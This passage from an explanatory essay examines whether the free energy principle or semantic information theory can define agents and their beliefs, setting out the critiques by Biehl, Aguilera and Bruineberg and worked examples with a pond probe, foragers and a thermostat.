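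The timer's ninth position corresponds to nine o'clock on seven different days. Baltieri and colleagues interpret this kind of correspondence as a belief about which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. The timer "believes" that it is nine o'clock on one of those days, and an hour later that it is ten o'clock on one of them. They call this possibilistic filtering. The list of possibilities updates exactly, so this is not the approximate inference that Biehl and Virgo left out.

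In this theory, a controller counts as having a model only if, from any initial state of the whole system, it eventually brings the thing it controls into a set of target states and keeps it there. This rules out the disconnected version of Sondik's machine, which controls nothing. However, a theorist chooses the target states, and the controller must be unable to influence the source of the disturbances. Baltieri and colleagues also find one of the standard assumptions "rather difficult to motivate".

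The resulting beliefs are also very limited. Once the controller has succeeded, its internal state changes as if it had no inputs, like the timer's. Its beliefs track a world that changes in a regular way, but observations never change them. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard Bayesian filtering as the more general notion of a model. A robotic vacuum cleaner can correct its map when it finds a sofa missing, but their timer-like controllers never make such corrections.

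## Definitions that derive beliefs from a boundary or from survival

We can read beliefs into any deterministic machine if we are free to invent the world that the beliefs are about. Two proposals avoid this problem by starting from the system's actual environment. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, derives beliefs from the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The theory of semantic information derives them from the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. If either proposal succeeded, embodiment and belief would no longer be separate requirements for an agent, because a system with the right kind of boundary, or the right way of surviving, would have beliefs.

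### Four kinds of state

If rain causes accidents only by making roads wet, then once we know how wet a road is, also knowing that it has rained doesn't help us predict accidents there. The wetness is a Markov blanket between the rain and the accidents. In general, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the things on either side of it statistically independent once we know the values in the set.

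Friston applies this idea to the boundary of a system. He divides the world into four kinds of state, illustrated here with a bacterium.

| Kind of state | In a bacterium | What can change it directly |
|---|---|---|
| External | Sugar in the water | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | Receptors | External, sensory and active states |
| Active | Flagella | Sensory, active and internal states |
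| Internal | Chemistry inside the cell | Sensory, active and internal states |

Random noise also affects all four. The inside and the outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states, which together form the blanket. The blanket need not be a physical surface. For example, retinal activity and eye movements could form a blanket between the visual cortex and the location of an object (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*).

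### What free energy measures

Variational free energy is a score for a belief in the light of some evidence. If $q(h)$ is the probability that the belief gives to a hypothesis $h$, and $e$ is the evidence, then

$$F = -\ln p(e) + \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{q(h)}{p(h \mid e)}.$$

The first term is the surprise, which is high when the evidence is improbable. The second is the divergence between the belief and the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise.

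Suppose the pond probe has spent 80% of its life in rich ponds, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. The sensor therefore reports algae 68% of the time and "none" 32% of the time. When it reports "none", the correct probability that the pond is rich is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32, or 0.5. When it reports algae, the correct probability is about 0.94.

| Report | Belief that the pond is rich | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
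|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| None | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
| None | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Algae | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |

The probe can lower its free energy in two ways. If it keeps its old belief of 0.80 after the report of "none", its free energy is 1.33, and correcting the belief lowers this to 1.14. To lower it further, the probe has to get a different report, for instance by moving to another pond. Perception and action are therefore both ways of lowering free energy. Because surprise depends on what the system usually encounters, lowering surprise also tends to keep the system in the conditions it has been living in.

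### Friston's argument

Friston argued in 2013 that any system that persists and has a Markov blanket will appear to do this. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divide his argument into six steps.

1. A system that persists keeps returning to the same range of states, so each state has a long-run probability. We can describe the system's average motion as a drift towards more probable states combined with a circulation, called solenoidal flow, that does not change the probabilities.
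2. Because of the blanket, we can describe the motion of the internal and active states without mentioning the external ones. These states move so as to make the combination of sensory, active and internal states more probable, which is to say less surprising.
3. Now let each internal state stand for a belief about the external states. Friston asserts that some assignment of beliefs will make the internal and active states move as if they were lowering free energy.
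4. The same motion therefore lowers surprise (step 2) and lowers surprise plus divergence (step 3). This is possible only if changes in the internal and active states make no difference to the divergence.
5. Friston concludes that the divergence must be at its minimum, so that the belief equals the correct posterior.
6. The internal states therefore "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference" about the world outside.

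This result would be remarkable because the argument requires only a boundary and persistence. Nobody has to design the system or choose an imagined world for it.

### Two counterexamples

Biehl and colleagues show that steps 3 and 5 are both invalid, using systems in which each kind of state is a single number that fluctuates at random and tends to return to zero.

In the system that refutes step 3, the only influence among the four states is that of the active state on the external state. The best estimate of the external state is a quarter of the active state. A belief that depends only on the internal state cannot track this estimate, because the internal state is unrelated to the other three. So the divergence changes whenever the active state does, and no assignment of beliefs gives the result Friston asserts.

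In the system that refutes step 5, each state influences its neighbours in a chain that runs from external to sensory to active to internal. The best estimate of the external state is half the sensory state $s$. Suppose we assign the same belief to every internal state, namely that the external state is about 10. With the spread that Biehl and colleagues use, the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10 - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2.$$

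This depends only on the sensory state, so changes in the internal and active states do not affect it, as step 4 requires. But when $s$ is 0, the divergence is 50, compared with 0.49 for the overconfident belief about the pond. A belief that ignores all the evidence therefore meets the conditions from which Friston concluded that the belief must be correct.

In newer versions of the argument, Friston and others say that the belief corresponds to the *most likely* internal state, given the sensory and active states, instead of the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but they doubt that it supports the same interpretation. The sensory and active states alone determine which internal state is most likely, so it is unclear why we should say that the beliefs are inside the system rather than in its boundary. The actual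 internal state may also rarely be near the most likely one.

Biehl and colleagues criticise only the claim that agents that minimise free energy arise wherever there is a suitable boundary, and they leave open whether someone could repair the argument for it. Their criticism does not affect programs that engineers build to minimise free energy.

### Blankets and memory

Biehl and colleagues also found two different definitions of a Markov blanket in this literature. The 2013 definition concerns which states directly influence which, as in the table of the four kinds of state. Later papers require the internal and external states to be statistically independent given the sensory and active states. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

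The pond probe with the lamp meets the first condition, because the pond affects its count only through the sensor's reports. But it fails the second condition. Suppose the latest report is algae and the lamp is on. The count could be 1 or 5, and the pond is much more likely to be rich if the count is 5. The count therefore carries information about the pond that the report and the lamp do not.

It fails the statistical condition because it has a memory. A robotic vacuum cleaner with a map of the room also fails, because the map contains information about furniture that its sensors are not currently detecting. The condition therefore excludes some of the clearest cases of machines with something like beliefs. A defender could count the memory as part of the blanket, but then the boundary would contain most of what the system believes.

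### How many systems qualify

A theorist can try to satisfy both conditions by assuming that no solenoidal flow links the boundary to the inside or the outside. Biehl and colleagues prove that if a system meets this assumption and the 2013 condition, its sensory states cannot directly influence its internal states, and its active states cannot directly influence the external states. The four kinds of state then form a chain like the one in the second counterexample. The sensory states can affect the internal states only through the system's own actions, so "sensory" is an odd name for them.

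Aguilera and colleagues asked how common it is for systems to meet the theory's assumptions. They studied linear systems with random noise and weak connections, the simplest case in which the theory could apply to something that perceives and acts. If the assumptions fail there, they think, they are unlikely to hold in anything as complicated as an organism. They found that the statistical blanket and the absence of solenoidal coupling hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet the assumptions need a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

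This is a serious problem for using the free energy principle to define agents. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to modulate its coupling with the environment in a way that the environment does not. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, the principle is least likely to apply to systems with this kind of asymmetry.

Their other main objection is that earlier papers treated the average motion described by the principle as a guide to how the system's average state would change. This average is taken over all the system's trajectories that pass through a given blanket state. Suppose half the trains passing through a station are going north and half south. Their average velocity there is zero, although every train is moving, and we could tell which way each was going if we knew where it had come from. Averaging the trajectories discards the system's history, which Aguilera and colleagues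 say is crucial for predicting its behaviour. They compare the principle to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which may be true but is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, defend the principle. They accept that Aguilera and colleagues have identified an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most likely state, and they credit the critique with helping researchers understand the theory's scope. However, they say that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially how each changes and where each is lowest. The two quantities are easy to confuse because they are equal whenever the belief is correct. But Ramstead and Sakthivadivel's point about them would not widen the range of suitable systems.

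Defenders had already weakened the claim about averages. Aguilera and colleagues note that in a newer version, a system appears to perform inference only in expectation. They think this version still has practical and conceptual problems, because the average can be uninformative about any particular trajectory.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues (2021) object on more philosophical grounds that the theory treats a modelling device as a physical boundary. Markov blankets come from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the variables in a model depend on one another. A blanket in such a diagram depends on which variables the modeller included. In a model where rain causes accidents only by wetting the road, the wetness of the road separates the rain from the accidents. If the modeller adds that rain also makes it harder for drivers to see, the wetness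 no longer separates them, although nothing about the road has changed.

Even if physics determines which variables exist, that does not determine which of them form the boundary. A bacterium keeps replacing the molecules in its membrane, and a glider moves across the cells of its grid, so no fixed set of variables remains the blanket of either.

Baltieri and colleagues cite Bruineberg and colleagues' worry that, without further constraints, everything might count as a system under the free energy principle. They also see the principle's breadth as an advantage, because it allows a society, a person and the person's cells to all be agents at once. It is reasonable to want this from a theory of agents, but the theory would also have to specify which other collections of matter are not agents.

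### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) starts from survival instead of a boundary. It defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that causally contributes to the system's continued existence. Information theory, by contrast, measures how strongly two things are correlated, regardless of whether the correlation matters to either of them.

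To measure this, we first need to say how well a system is managing to exist. They use negative entropy as the viability measure:

$$V = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$ at the end of a chosen period. If its state is certain, $V$ is 0. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, $V$ is −3.

Entropy is relevant because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of around $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. A system with high entropy spreads its probability over so many states that little of it can fall on the living ones. Suppose that a simpler system has $2^{100}$ possible states and can function in $2^{10}$ of them. If its entropy is 55 bits, its chance of functioning is at most about

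$$\frac{100 - 55}{100 - 10} = 0.5.$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee survival, because a distribution can have low entropy and still miss the viable states. An organism that turned to stone, for example, would have very low entropy but would be dead. They also acknowledge that the measure doesn't distinguish a human from a rhinoceros, and they say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They consider this less arbitrary than choosing a goal, because their function applies to any physical system, and almost any goal requires a system to continue existing.

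The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment. In effect, we take many copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and shuffle them so that each is in surroundings typical of the group but no longer matched to it. We then let time pass and see how much viability has fallen compared with the copies we left alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe three cases:

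- If we move rocks between fields and wait a year, they are no more likely to have crumbled.
- If we move hurricanes to other places with warm oceans and cool air, they are in much the same condition an hour later.
- If we move birds that have hidden food to other parts of the forest, they cannot find it, and over a year more of them die.

The birds' information therefore contributed a great deal to their viability, while the information that the rocks and hurricanes had contributed little or nothing to theirs. The hurricane is a useful case because, like an organism, it needs a constant flow of energy. The value of information also depends on the period considered. A well-fed bird could probably do without its hidden food for an hour, so its memory of where the food is would contribute almost nothing to its viability in that time.

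### A small forager

Scrambling all the information shows how much it contributes to the system's viability in total, but not which parts matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, which removes some distinctions and keeps others. They define the amount of semantic information as the least information that we can leave in place without changing the system's viability.

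Their worked example is a simulated agent in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is. At each step, it moves towards the food, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. If it does not eat within five steps, it dies.

The agent starts with $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information, because the food is equally likely to be in any of the five locations. But if the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat immediately, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, near the middle or at the right end. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the semantic information is

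$$\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 \tfrac{5}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

About 60% of what the agent knows therefore matters to its survival. Scrambling all of it lowers viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the information the agent had. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this ratio as comparing the benefit of the information with the work needed to acquire it, because thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of work for each bit.

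The figure of 22.1 depends heavily on their choice to give death an entropy of 100 bits, which means that every 1% of agents that starve lowers viability by about one bit. The figure of 1.37 is less arbitrary, since it depends only on which distinctions affect viability.

They also tried an agent that moves away from the food it knows about. This agent has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer if it knew less.

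In these examples, the system has its information from the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define another version for information that a system acquires, as a bacterium does when it senses sugar. Here they scramble the transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state based on the system's own present state.

### How much a forager needs to sense

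*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies this second version to a more realistic forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel at a fixed rate, and dies when the fuel runs out. Food keeps appearing at random places and decaying. The forager turns towards food within its sensing radius $R$ and collects any food within a smaller radius $r$. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime instead of its negative entropy.

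Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the direction in which the forager turns. At noise level $\eta$, the direction can be wrong by up to 180 × $\eta$ degrees either way, and the forager gains $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits of information each time it detects food. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

Moderate noise made almost no difference. Expected lifetime stayed close to its original value until the noise reached a critical level, and then fell sharply. The critical level is

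$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi} \sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R},$$

which is where the forager starts to miss some of the food it aims at. For example, if it can collect food at half the distance at which it senses it, it can be wrong by up to 30 degrees and still pass close enough. It then needs $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits for each detection. If it can collect food at only a tenth of its sensing distance, it can be wrong by less than 6 degrees and needs about 5 bits.

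This threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. Sowinski and colleagues also tried foragers that wander at random, pause their search for food or vary their speed, and found the same threshold for all. An extra bit extends a forager's life most near the threshold, which the team suggests might help explain how systems become agents.

The model also has an awkward implication for a definition of agency. Its formula for the lifetime of a completely blind forager is

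$$\frac{s_0/\mu}{1 - v/v^*},$$

where $s_0$ is the fuel it starts with, $\mu$ is the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ is its speed and $v^*$ is a limit that depends partly on how plentiful the food is. At half the limit, it lives twice as long as its initial fuel would last, because it runs into some food by chance. As its speed approaches the limit, its expected lifetime grows without bound. A forager in such rich surroundings would lose nothing if we scrambled its senses, so it would have no semantic information, even if it sensed food and turned towards it exactly as before.

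### Which systems count as agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. They leave open whether the best measure is the amount of that information, its effect on viability or the ratio of benefit to cost. The forager that flees its food scores as well as the normal one on the amount of information but badly on the other two measures.

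They also suggest a way to find agents without knowing in advance where they are. We could try different boundaries, periods and starting conditions, and choose the ones that score highest. This is a possible solution to the problem of choosing between frames of reference, which Abel and colleagues described as open. Someone would still have to decide what counts as viability, but the score would give a reason to draw the boundary around a bird rather than around a bird and half a tree.

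The table compares the two proposals on three of the test systems. Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves discuss the rock and the bacterium. The other verdicts are inferences.

| System | Free energy principle | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Its surface separates its interior from the air, and its inner temperature follows the air's, so on Friston's original argument it appears to infer the weather | Almost none, because a rock lasts as long in one field as in another |
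| Thermostat | On the same argument, it appears to infer the temperature of the room | None, if wrong readings do not shorten its life |
| Bacterium | It appears to infer where the sugar is, but its asymmetries and any memory of earlier sugar levels may break the conditions | A significant amount, because scrambling what it senses makes it more likely to starve |

Even if we ignore the counterexamples, the free energy principle does a poor job of identifying agents. Friston's original version admits all three, so it cannot be a sufficient condition for agency. The stricter conditions may make matters worse, because a rock may satisfy them better than a bacterium does. Heat flows through a rock from one layer to the next, and neighbouring layers affect each other in much the same way, much like the chain in which both definitions of a blanket hold.

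Semantic information gives more plausible answers, but the table oversimplifies the thermostat. The thermostat's owner is part of its environment. If its readings were scrambled, the house would get cold, and the owner would probably throw the thermostat away within a year. Over a year, then, its information about the room would help keep it in existence, and it would count as an agent to some degree. So would a language model whose developers delete it if it answers badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert require only that the information cause the system to persist, not that the system persist through its own activity. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the norm in these cases belongs to the owner or the developers. Adding their requirement of self-maintenance would exclude both cases, but semantic information would then be only one of several conditions for agency.

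### Whether useful information is belief

Semantic information captures one sense in which a belief can belong to the system itself. Scrambling the sensor's reports would harm the probe that is powered by algae but not the one that only lights a lamp, and this is true whatever an observer thinks the count means.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define what a system's state is about, which they call its semantic content. This is the probability distribution over the environment's states, given that the system is in that state, after scrambling everything that makes no difference to viability. The definition amounts to an interpretation map, but unlike those of Virgo and colleagues, it comes from actual correlations, so an observer cannot choose it freely. Biehl and Virgo point out that the original version of the free energy principle also derives a system's model from its actual environment,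 so the model cannot differ from that environment.

However, this procedure may not give the belief we would naturally attribute to the system. Suppose the small forager knows that its food is in location 2. The distinction between locations 2, 3 and 4 doesn't affect its survival, so the semantic content of its state is that the food is in one of those three, with a probability of 1/3 each. Yet the forager moves towards location 2, and one that knew its food was in location 4 would move the other way. To predict these movements, we would have to attribute the more exact belief to it.

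Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory also has difficulty accounting for error. They say that a theory of semantic information should allow a system to misrepresent the world, and they think theirs does so whenever information has a negative value. But the agent that flees its food has accurate information about where the food is, and dies because of how it uses that information. A hunger striker also knows where the food is, and it would be wrong to call that knowledge a false belief just because it does not lead to a meal.

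Many beliefs have no bearing on survival. Someone who believes that Cronos was the father of Zeus will probably live as long as someone who has never heard of either, so on this theory the belief carries no semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the question of what internal models or representations a system has, and do not claim to have defined belief. Their measure can show that a bird's memory of where it hid its food matters to the bird, but the bird's memory of an empty branch would count as meaningless, although the two memories might work in the same way.
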